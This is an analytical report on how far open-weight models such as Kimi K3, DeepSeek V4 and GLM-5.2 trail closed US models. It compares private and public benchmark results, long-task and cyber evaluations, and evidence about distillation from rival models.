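V4 and GPT-5.4 mini score about the same on most of CAISI's tests. They scored 74% and 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, 44% and 41% on PortBench, which is private, and 74% each on FrontierScience. This is about the closest the public record has to a matched-score comparison, and V4 shows no extra weakness on the private test. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 mini without distillation, this result counts against the matched-score claim. But developers often distil small models from larger ones, so both models could have the same weakness.

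### Kimi K3's mixed results

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then by far the largest open-weight model. In Moonshot's own results, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 solved only about 39% of Tier 4, the hardest part, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored close to 90%. The figures come from Epoch AI, which runs the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model about seven months old. OpenAI's access to the problems might have helped its own models, but it does not explain Anthropic's results.

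Even so, K3's FrontierMath result does not show that its headline scores were inflated. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks included no serious test of mathematics, and scaling01 notes that 24 of them tested vision or agentic work (using tools over many steps). Moonshot's results could all be accurate and still leave out one of K3's weakest subjects. A buyer who treated them as a measure of general ability would have been misled by the selection of tests, which is a different problem from contamination.

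K3 ranked second on another private test, AA-Briefcase, in which models work through large collections of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports a rating of 1543 for K3, behind Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its general Intelligence Index, behind both of those models. K3 therefore did better against GPT-5.6 Sol on the private test than on the overall index, whereas score inflation would produce the opposite pattern.

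K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5, and used more steps. This persistence is useful, but a test with tight limits on time or steps might have ranked K3 lower.

K3's standing varies a lot by subject in tests by the company Vals AI. Gradient compares K3 with the best closed models on data sets that Vals keeps private. K3 nearly matched Fable 5 on questions about long credit agreements (71.6% to 71.8%) but trailed Claude Opus 5 on legal research (44.2% to 55.3%). Opus 5 ranked first in both medical coding and mortgage tax, where K3 ranked 18th of 76 models and 33rd of 90, respectively.

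Gradient's explanation is that closed laboratories pay experts billions of dollars for training data in fields such as law, while coding answers are easy to check automatically and therefore easy to train on. The firm invests in companies that sell specialised AI, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the explanation fits the scores. The explanation also predicts gaps unrelated to whether a test is secret.

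Some differences between developers' scores and independent ones come simply from the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot reported 88.3% for K3 with its own harness, while Vals measured 80.9% with the harness it uses for every model. Vals's score is fairer for comparing models, but Moonshot's may be closer to what K3 can do for a user with Moonshot's software.

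### Secrecy, difficulty and subject

Private benchmarks are often harder than public ones and cover different subjects, so a larger gap on private benchmarks does not prove that secrecy is the cause. The May 2026 count cannot separate these explanations. By subject, its gap is largest for reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks are private.

The gap between two models can vary widely across public benchmarks. CAISI (2025) compared Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking with GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, K2 Thinking scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%, a gap of 0.05 in log-odds. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they scored 40.0% and 73.5%, a gap of 1.43. Gaps also vary across private tests such as those from Vals, where K3's deficit was 0.01 in log-odds for credit agreements and 0.45 for legal research. The variation within each kind of benchmark is about as large as any difference between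 the two kinds.

Difficulty is hardest to rule out as an explanation in mathematics. V4 and GLM-5.2 scored above 95% on all three of CAISI's public contests, so those tests could not have shown a large deficit. FrontierMath is private but also much harder, so K3's 39% there could reflect a weakness at advanced mathematics that a public test of the same difficulty might have shown equally well.

The CTF-Archive-Diamond result fits the secrecy explanation least well, because the benchmark is public and V4 still trailed Opus 4.6 by almost as much as on the private tests. However, DeepSeek did not include this benchmark in its own report, and a developer has little reason to train for a test that few customers have heard of. V4 did not appear to struggle as much on FrontierScience, so obscurity alone does not explain the result. The skill being tested seems to matter at least as much.

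Separating secrecy from the other two explanations requires public and private questions of the same kind. The *GIM* benchmark has both, and new exams come close if they are about as hard as the old ones. SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench cover the same subject but test different skills, and CAISI allowed models twice as many tokens on PortBench. The larger gaps on private tests are real and matter to anyone choosing a model for that kind of work, but they are only moderate evidence that open-weight developers' public scores are inflated.

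### Smaller estimates and the models of autumn 2026

Other evaluators have found smaller gaps, mostly with public tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined four benchmarks of coding, web research and customer service, choosing newer tests to limit memorisation. Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. In the previous generation, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview.

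The six-month figure matches that of CAISI, which also placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2. This is less surprising given that CAISI's July results included only one private test among nine capability tests, and none of the nine was ARC-AGI-2. The change in tests may explain part of the fall from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2.

Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for daily work, even though K3 beat it on their combined measure. One reason they give is Anthropic's better software. The other is that developers can raise public scores by building training tasks that closely resemble the tests.

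Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows a fairly short gap. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open-weight models were three months behind on average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Epoch's average in September 2026 as about four months. For K3, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index, which mostly weights agentic work and coding, and a preliminary 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. The choice of tests in an index can evidently change the estimate as much as keeping tests private appears to.

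Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. Willison (2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, second to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the index then combined ten tests, including the private AA-Briefcase. The combined score cannot show whether K3.1 Pro does relatively worse on private tests.

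EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 67.2% on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Artificial Analysis tested it. Moonshot had reported 65.7%, so it did not exaggerate this result. The article also says that by early December K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on the Intelligence Index, 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. The release of stronger closed models could have widened the gap, but could not by itself have lowered K3.1 Pro's score from 55, so the index must have changed. A change in its tests may also explain some of the wider gap.

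On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind. Ergo's longer lag shows that an open-weight model can trail the frontier for reasons other than being Chinese.

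## Released models on long tasks

A three-month lag on a general index gives little idea of how a model would handle work that takes a person days. Such work is more than a series of short tasks. The research group METR measures how well AI models work on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers earlier attempts.

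A model working on a long task has to plan before it knows what it will find, go back when an early assumption proves wrong, and keep track of a record that grows with every command it runs. *Staying on Task* (2026) tested the last of these skills in eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that their average accuracy fell as the input grew. At 128,000 tokens, removing the numbers from rows of data hurt accuracy more than shuffling the numbered rows, which suggests that the models used the numbers to find their place. The study doesn't compare these models with closed ones, which often declined the task. Its prompts also told the models not to think before answering.

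Even without these demands, any slightly weaker model falls further behind as tasks get longer, because its extra errors compound. A large gap on a long test is evidence of a specific weakness on long tasks only if it is larger than compounding errors alone would produce.

The arithmetic is only a rough guide to real tasks because it assumes that failures happen by chance and can occur at any step. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Many long tasks evidently include something that a particular model cannot do, even with repeated attempts.

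### Kimi K3 in a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

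The first two columns of figures in the table are results, and the last two are calculated assuming that every step is equally hard and that the first failure ends the run. If p is the chance of passing a step, the expected number of steps passed is p + p² + … + p³², and the chance of finishing is p³².

| Model | Average steps reached | Runs finished | Error rate per step that fits the average | Predicted share of runs finished |
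|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two | 0.7% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 | 4.2% | 25% |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None | 7.8% | 8% |

For any average, there is an error rate that fits it, so only the last column tests the arithmetic. Both K3 and the US models finished somewhat less often than predicted, perhaps because the later steps are harder, but ten runs are too few to rule out chance. K3's result can therefore be explained without a special weakness at long tasks, but only if K3 made about six times as many errors per step as the US models. That difference is too large to describe K3 as nearly equal to them, with a small deficit that grew with task length.

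The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets toward a working exploit. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%. K3 never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. With only 41 flaws tested, K3's true success rate for that outcome could still be as high as about 7%.

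The most severe outcome comes last and is also the hardest to achieve, so this test can't distinguish trouble with long tasks from a lack of technical skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* supports the second explanation. It suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on other subjects, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. K3 would then be weaker at cybersecurity on tasks of any length.

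The institutes tested the US models with system-level safeguards switched off, so the results reflect the models' full ability rather than what the public can use. K3's hosting arrangements also limited the institutes to a small selection of tests, which did not include UK AISI's shorter cyber tasks. Without those results, we cannot tell whether K3 did worse on the simulated attack than its skill on short tasks would predict.

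### Short cyber tasks compared with long ones

UK AISI did make that comparison for two other open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested them on 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, and on the same 32-step attack. The table shows which closed models performed most like them on the narrow tasks and on the attack.

| Open-weight model | Level on narrow tasks | Level on the 32-step attack |
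|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |

Both open-weight models did relatively worse on the long attack than on narrow tasks. V4's drop was larger. It matched Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks, but on the long attack it fell behind Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading cyber models. UK AISI reports broadly consistent results on its other simulated networks.

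This pattern is harder to explain by arithmetic, because two models with the same error rate should match each other on both short and long tasks. The result also resembles the matched-score claim, since V4 scored about the same as a closed model on one test and worse on another. But too little is public about how V4 and the closed models were trained to say which of them are distilled.

Measurement error could account for part of the drop. A test of 70 tasks could easily miss a true difference of five or six percentage points. If the long attack were a string of narrow tasks, a model that passes 70% of them would get through 2.3 on average before its first failure, and one that passes 64% would get through 1.8. A difference of that size might explain GLM-5.2's drop from Opus 4.6's level to that of the model just before it, but it is a less convincing explanation for V4's drop.

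The long attack may also need skills that the narrow tasks don't cover. UK AISI calls the comparison on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. It also says it can't tell from the record whether a stalled model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going. V4's drop is the best evidence so far that a released open-weight model is weaker on long tasks than its short-task results imply, but it comes from one subject and a handful of tests.

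In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested K3 on tasks of increasing scope. K3 did well on bounded technical tasks. On CyScenarioBench, which uses multi-stage attack scenarios, it was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve any challenge. GLM-5.2 had often completed an early stage but failed to finish. On FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real software, K3 made progress but did not solve any challenges.

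Irregular concludes that K3 is much more reliable over long sessions than earlier open-weight models, and that the remaining gap is less about basic knowledge than about staying coherent and recovering from setbacks. But FrontierCyber's tasks are harder as well as longer, so length may not be why K3 failed them. The gap is also changing quickly. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model, open or closed, scored zero on CyScenarioBench.

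### How token limits affect the comparison

A model that needs many tokens may reach the token limit on a task it could otherwise complete. UK AISI's main comparison allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a narrow task and 100 million for the long attack. If the lower limit had held the closed models back, the open-weight models would have looked too strong on narrow tasks. But when UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

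GLM-5.2's result on the long attack is not explained by slowness either. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. More tokens would therefore help it much less than they would help a model that was still advancing.

Limits could matter more for K3, which tends to work for longer. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that all of K3's benchmark scores come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests. Generous limits therefore favour K3, and it would probably look weaker at equal token use.

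A comparison at equal cost would instead give DeepSeek's V4 many more attempts. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4, so the price of one Opus run would pay for about 71 runs of V4. Repeated attempts help a model that succeeds occasionally, but not one that stalls at the same step every time. At K3's rate of one success in ten, ten independent attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

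### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR pays professionals to do its tasks, most of which involve software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. This puts models on a common scale of task length, which would be ideal for testing whether open-weight models fall behind as tasks get longer.

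METR has published few results for Chinese models. In its preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work on their own about as well as leading models from late 2024. METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its time-horizon measurements in November 2025, but its list of updates through May 2026 includes no later Chinese model. The listed measurements therefore don't include V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, the models whose reputations are most in dispute.

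In a forum post, louismegatron used METR's older data to compare Chinese models with American ones released around the same time, such as K2 Thinking with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. He found that the Chinese models could do about as well if they had two attempts at each task, and would still cost less. On a task that the American model completes half the time, a model that needs two attempts to match it succeeds about 29% of the time on each attempt. By the per-step arithmetic, that model makes about 1.8 times as many errors as the American one, and its horizon is a little over half as long. The gap is substantial, but the higher error rate could explain it without any special weakness at long tasks. The user would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

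Horizons have since become harder to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An open-weight model with half that horizon would still fall inside the interval. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's results for older Chinese models therefore can't show how today's models compare.

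### Long software projects and office work

An open-weight model can improve quickly on long software tasks and still be far behind the leader. In *the marathon gap*, harryfloyd reports that GLM-5.2's score on a "marathon" test rose from 1 to 13 in a single version, but was still only half the leader's. harryfloyd argues in the newsletter that open models have nearly caught up on short tasks, while reliability on long ones remains scarce.

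On a very hard test, a model can score half as much as the leader without having a special weakness, because a fairly ordinary difference in skill can produce that gap. If the scores are percentages of tasks finished, and every step has to go right, a model that makes about 1.5 times as many errors per step as the leader will finish 13% of tasks when the leader finishes 26%.

Even leading models fail most tasks on some of these tests. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave 17 models tasks that averaged 239 rounds of interaction, 9.8 million tokens and 89 minutes per run. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks, and the average was 6.4%. The benchmark's partial-credit scores show that many failed runs made real progress. Counting only finished tasks would not distinguish a model that regularly gets halfway from one that achieves nothing.

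Kimi K3 does much better in some kinds of long work than in cyberattacks. On AA-Briefcase, the private test of office projects described earlier, its overall rating was only 31 points below Fable 5's. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would therefore win about 54% of direct comparisons. Artificial Analysis reports that K3 met 51% of the marking criteria, against 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap to Fable 5 is about 0.2 in log-odds, which is small for such long tasks. K3's presentation was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

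scaling01 reports that K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing fast low-level code for graphics processors, and considers its coding comparable to that of current American models. Moonshot's list of benchmarks included two demanding tests of longer software work, SWE-Marathon and ProgramBench, but no tests of long contexts. These results make it unlikely that K3 is generally weak at long tasks. Its large deficits in cybersecurity probably have more to do with the subject than with task length.

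Moonshot's later model, K3.1 Pro, seems to have improved further at long tasks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes particularly large gains in tasks that involve repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. Cyber tests will be a poor guide to K3.1 Pro's overall progress on long tasks, because Moonshot says it deliberately reduced the model's offensive abilities (*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, AsiaOne, 2026).

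### Students trained on agents' transcripts

Controlled experiments could show how distillation affects performance on long tasks, but few exist. Most compare students trained in different ways, rather than comparing a student with an undistilled model that matches it on short tasks.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments, in *OpenThoughts-Agent*. They trained students on transcripts, which record a teacher's commands and the computer's replies during a task. After more than 100 smaller experiments, they used SFT to train Qwen3-32B on 100,000 transcripts from the Chinese model GLM-4.7, producing OpenThinkerAgent-32B. They set aside the last five benchmarks in the table until they had settled on their method. The other two trained models also started from Qwen3-32B.

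| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | OpenThinkerAgent-32B (SFT) | Nemotron-Terminal-32B (SFT) | A model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 29.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 7.5% | 26.2% | 25.1% | 4.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 28.9% | 32.4% | 24.9% | 27.3% |
| BFCL-Parity (tool calls) | 68.3% | 85.9% | 69.1% | 77.2% |
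| MedAgentBench (healthcare) | 6.8% | 47.8% | 62.6% | 8.7% |
| GAIA-127 (general assistance) | 9.7% | 23.6% | 22.3% | 16.5% |
| FinanceAgent-Terminal (finance) | 9.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 10.0% |

OpenThinkerAgent improved on every test, and some of its largest gains were on the reserved tests. Training on transcripts can therefore teach skills that carry over to new kinds of agentic work.

The last two columns come close to a matched-score comparison, because Nemotron-Terminal and the model trained by reinforcement learning scored almost the same on SWE-Bench Verified. Nemotron-Terminal scored far higher on Terminal-Bench, healthcare and finance, higher on GAIA, and lower on Aider Polyglot and tool calls. This is mostly the opposite of what the matched-score claim predicts. However, Nemotron-Terminal was trained on 264,000 examples and the other model on 4,500, so the amount and variety of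 training may matter more than the method.

The student's success also depends on which teacher wrote the transcripts. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teachers on the benchmarks, but its 8-billion-parameter students were the weakest. They scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 8.6% for students of GLM-4.7. A student may therefore do poorly on long tasks because its teacher's transcripts are hard to learn from, even when the teacher is strong.

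Students need examples of long tasks to learn how to do them. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on four-step workflows failed on longer ones. After training on 16-step examples, models of all three sizes tested completed many workflows of that length. This fits the coverage argument, with length as one thing the training data has to cover. Raoof and colleagues likewise got better students by discarding transcripts with fewer than five turns, even when they kept the total amount of text the same.

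More long transcripts do not always help, though. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found that a student trained on short transcripts and then on half of the long ones was more reliable than one trained on the full set of long transcripts. By contrast, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) found no sign that the benefit of adding transcripts was levelling off. Its transcripts came from DeepSeek V4 Pro and averaged about 54 turns in a sample of tasks.

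*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives more direct evidence about how students fail. In this study, the teacher sometimes stepped in during the student's attempt. This helped most on tasks that needed the most interaction, and it helped a 0.6-billion-parameter student more than a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Compounding error would produce both results, since a weak student on a long task is the most likely to end up in situations its teacher rarely meets. Imitator models are hundreds of times larger than these students, so the effect may be much weaker in them.

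Students can also inherit a teacher's weaknesses. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) distilled a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 4-billion-parameter one, which ran out of turns almost as often as its teacher. After the researchers corrected how the teacher scored its student's work, the new student ran out about half as often. A test with a generous turn limit might have missed this weakness.

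The same kind of training can help or hurt depending on the harness. *QLORA SFT Distillation Effects on Qwen3.6 27B Agentic Coding Harness Fluency* (2026), a practitioner's write-up, reports that a student trained on successful transcripts scored 34.8% in one harness, up from 24.7% for the original model. In another harness, a student trained on a revised set scored 28.1%, down from 42.7%. Each figure comes from a single run of 89 tasks. A third student, trained on transcripts that included the teacher's reasoning, almost matched the original model in the second harness, but it often kept exploring until its time ran out. It had one hour per task, compared with three for the original model, so the shorter limit may have caused some of its failures.

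Reinforcement learning after distillation can reduce this wandering. When Raoof and colleagues applied it to an 8-billion-parameter student, the model replaced loops of thinking and searching with a shorter routine of exploring, fixing and submitting. Its score rose from 23.7% to 35.7% on a subset of SWE-Bench Verified and from 6.7% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The same method barely helped a model that had not first learned from transcripts. That model scored only 1.0% and 1.9% on those tests.

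## Whether distillation causes the gap

Experiments on student models trained for research show what distillation can do when the whole training process is known. Attributing the results of DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 to distillation also requires knowing how much their developers distilled from other models and what that data added to the finished models. Several other causes could produce the same results.

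A developer that copies a stronger model will usually end up closer to it overall, but copying misleads evaluators only if it raises headline scores more than it raises performance on unseen tasks. Suppose a model would score 80% on a headline benchmark and 50% on an unseen test without copied data. If copying lifts these scores to 90% and 70%, they rise by about the same amount in log-odds (0.81 and 0.85), so the headline gain is a fair guide to the model's progress. If copying lifts them to 90% and 60%, the unseen score rises only half as much as the headline score (0.41), so the headline gain exaggerates the model's progress.

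### Allegations and denials

Most of the published numbers come from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, in a letter dated 10 June. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, and that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

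| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

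The targets listed for Alibaba come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP. The report notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic says it identified the first three companies with high confidence, but it competes with all four and used the accusations in its February post to argue for export controls on chips.

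Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs, Just Security reports. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They named the same four companies, plus StepFun and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2. They say that the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that DeepSeek used such data to train R1 and V3. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

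China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The second point is more a defence of the practice than a denial that it took place. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run Global Times, also object that the agencies provided no evidence.

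Even if every count is right, the companies obtained very different amounts of data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens, which is roughly 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total about 1.2 billion tokens, Moonshot's 26 billion and Alibaba's 220 billion. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 into smaller models required around 4 billion tokens. MiniMax and Alibaba could therefore have run a very large distillation on Claude's answers alone. DeepSeek's known share is small, although it may have taken more from other American models.

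The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. Kim, Luo and colleagues found that training on reasoning of this kind made a student model much worse at mathematics. Their student was trained on text it had written itself, and DeepSeek may have filtered or rewritten what it collected, so its models may not have been harmed in the same way. Still, a million exchanges of this kind could be much less useful than a million original reasoning traces.

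### What detection methods can establish

An outsider can look for signs of copying in the finished model. Some Chinese models generate responses that identify them as Claude. Lambert attributes this to SFT on Claude's text in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Such responses are weak evidence of copying by themselves, because a model can also learn these phrases from web pages that contain other models' answers.

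*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more careful method. It compares the suspected student with an earlier version of the same model, using text from several possible teachers. For each teacher, the researchers calculate ℓ, the average negative log-probability per token of that teacher's text, under both versions. The score is ℓ_R − ℓ_S, where R is the earlier version and S is the suspected student. A high score means that the teacher's text became much more probable between the two versions, as it would if the developer had trained on it.

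The earlier version is essential because some text is easy for any model to predict. When Rawat and colleagues used only the student's probabilities, they never identified the teacher for students of Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. With the earlier version as a reference, they identified the teacher of each of the 19 students they had trained for the test. They also picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1's traces.

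Determining whether a model had any teacher is harder. The researchers answered yes if the top candidate's score was far enough ahead of the second. They were right in 63 of 76 trials when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, but in only 46 of 76 when they had set it using different teachers. Guessing would give 38. In five of 19 trials where the true teacher was not among the candidates, they wrongly identified another model as the teacher.

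The method also fails without the teacher's reasoning. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, they did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven models. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can hide their models' full reasoning, so an investigator may not have the text the test requires.

A preliminary test of released models ranked R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released two months after R1. Among the candidate teachers of R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and an early version of QwQ ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues warn against firm conclusions in either case, because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, this complicates some of the earlier comparisons. Li and Goyal's results on recovery from misleading reasoning, for example, include it among the models trained by reinforcement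 learning.

These tests assume one teacher and a student whose last stage of training was SFT. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 went through much more training, so a negative result for them would mean little. A positive result would not show how much the copying helped. In one experiment, 32 examples from a teacher were enough to identify it, but so few are unlikely to have made the student much more capable.

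### How much copied outputs contribute

Lambert was replying to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. A strong model could help at that stage by grading the student's attempts. Lambert doubts that this matters much, because such grading is messy and he thinks the best American models are too expensive for it.

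The figures for DeepSeek support him. A developer that trains on a million prompts and makes 16 attempts at each would need 16 million grades. If DeepSeek had used all its 150,000 alleged exchanges for grading, they would have covered fewer than 10,000 prompts at 16 attempts each. Lambert guesses that DeepSeek used the exchanges for a small experiment or to get an internal model started.

In his view, copied outputs matter most in SFT, where they give a model its first examples of how to reason. They are especially useful when a developer enters a new subject. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. As the reinforcement learning that follows has grown, SFT has contributed a smaller share of the final performance.

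Lambert also doubts that developers need the strongest American models as teachers. Research teams have often trained better students with smaller or weaker teachers, as Guha and colleagues did with QwQ-32B and Raoof and colleagues did with GLM-4.7. A Chinese developer might therefore lose little by switching to an open-weight teacher. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 or GLM-5.2. His view contradicts the White House's reported accusation that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Fable, though Moonshot could have distilled earlier Claude models.

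Others give distillation a larger role. Anthropic claims that the Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In their December post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide the sources of Chinese progress into homegrown ones, such as domestic chips and talent, and ones derived from the United States, such as smuggled chips and purchased training tasks. They single out distillation from the second group because its influence is "plausibly significant" and it is relatively easy to stop.

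The researcher Gavin Leech published a rough estimate of how much different factors had contributed to K3. mtslive's *America First* takes the estimate as a sign that a slower pace in the United States would probably slow open-weight models elsewhere too. But the article also calls the whole discussion speculative, says it is unclear how confident Leech would be in his figures, and credits Chinese laboratories with techniques that American ones have since adopted.

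Any such estimate is difficult because the stages of training depend on one another. Raoof and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter student scored 35.7% on a subset of SWE-Bench Verified after SFT on a teacher's transcripts followed by reinforcement learning. It scored 23.7% with SFT alone, and a model with reinforcement learning alone scored 1.0%. Leaving out the transcripts therefore lowered the score by 34.7 points, or 97% of the final score, and leaving out reinforcement learning lowered it by 12 points, or 34%. These shares add up to 131% because part of the score depended on having both stages. Lambert's claim that later training now supplies most of the improvement is therefore compatible with his opponents' claim that it would have achieved little without a teacher's examples to start from.

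The teacher in that experiment was a Chinese open-weight model. Evidence that a developer depends heavily on distillation is therefore not evidence that it depends on an American rival.

Epoch AI takes a middle position on the size of the effect, guessing that distillation lets a developer reach a given level with several times less computing power, but not ten times less, the rough size of the disadvantage many Chinese companies face. The effect varies widely by subject. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI estimates that Qwen models distilled from R1 matched models with several times more pretraining. On mathematics, it estimates that they matched models with at least hundreds of times more. Such uneven gains are a reason for suspicion, because a developer could make a distilled model look much better by reporting the subjects that benefited most.

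Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models do not settle the dispute. SCSP estimates from a chart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index that the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and about 9 in November 2025. The US agencies date the copying from at least late 2024, so most of the catching up happened before the period they describe, and the lead widened during that period. But it might have widened more without copying. SCSP says that benchmark results cannot separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation.

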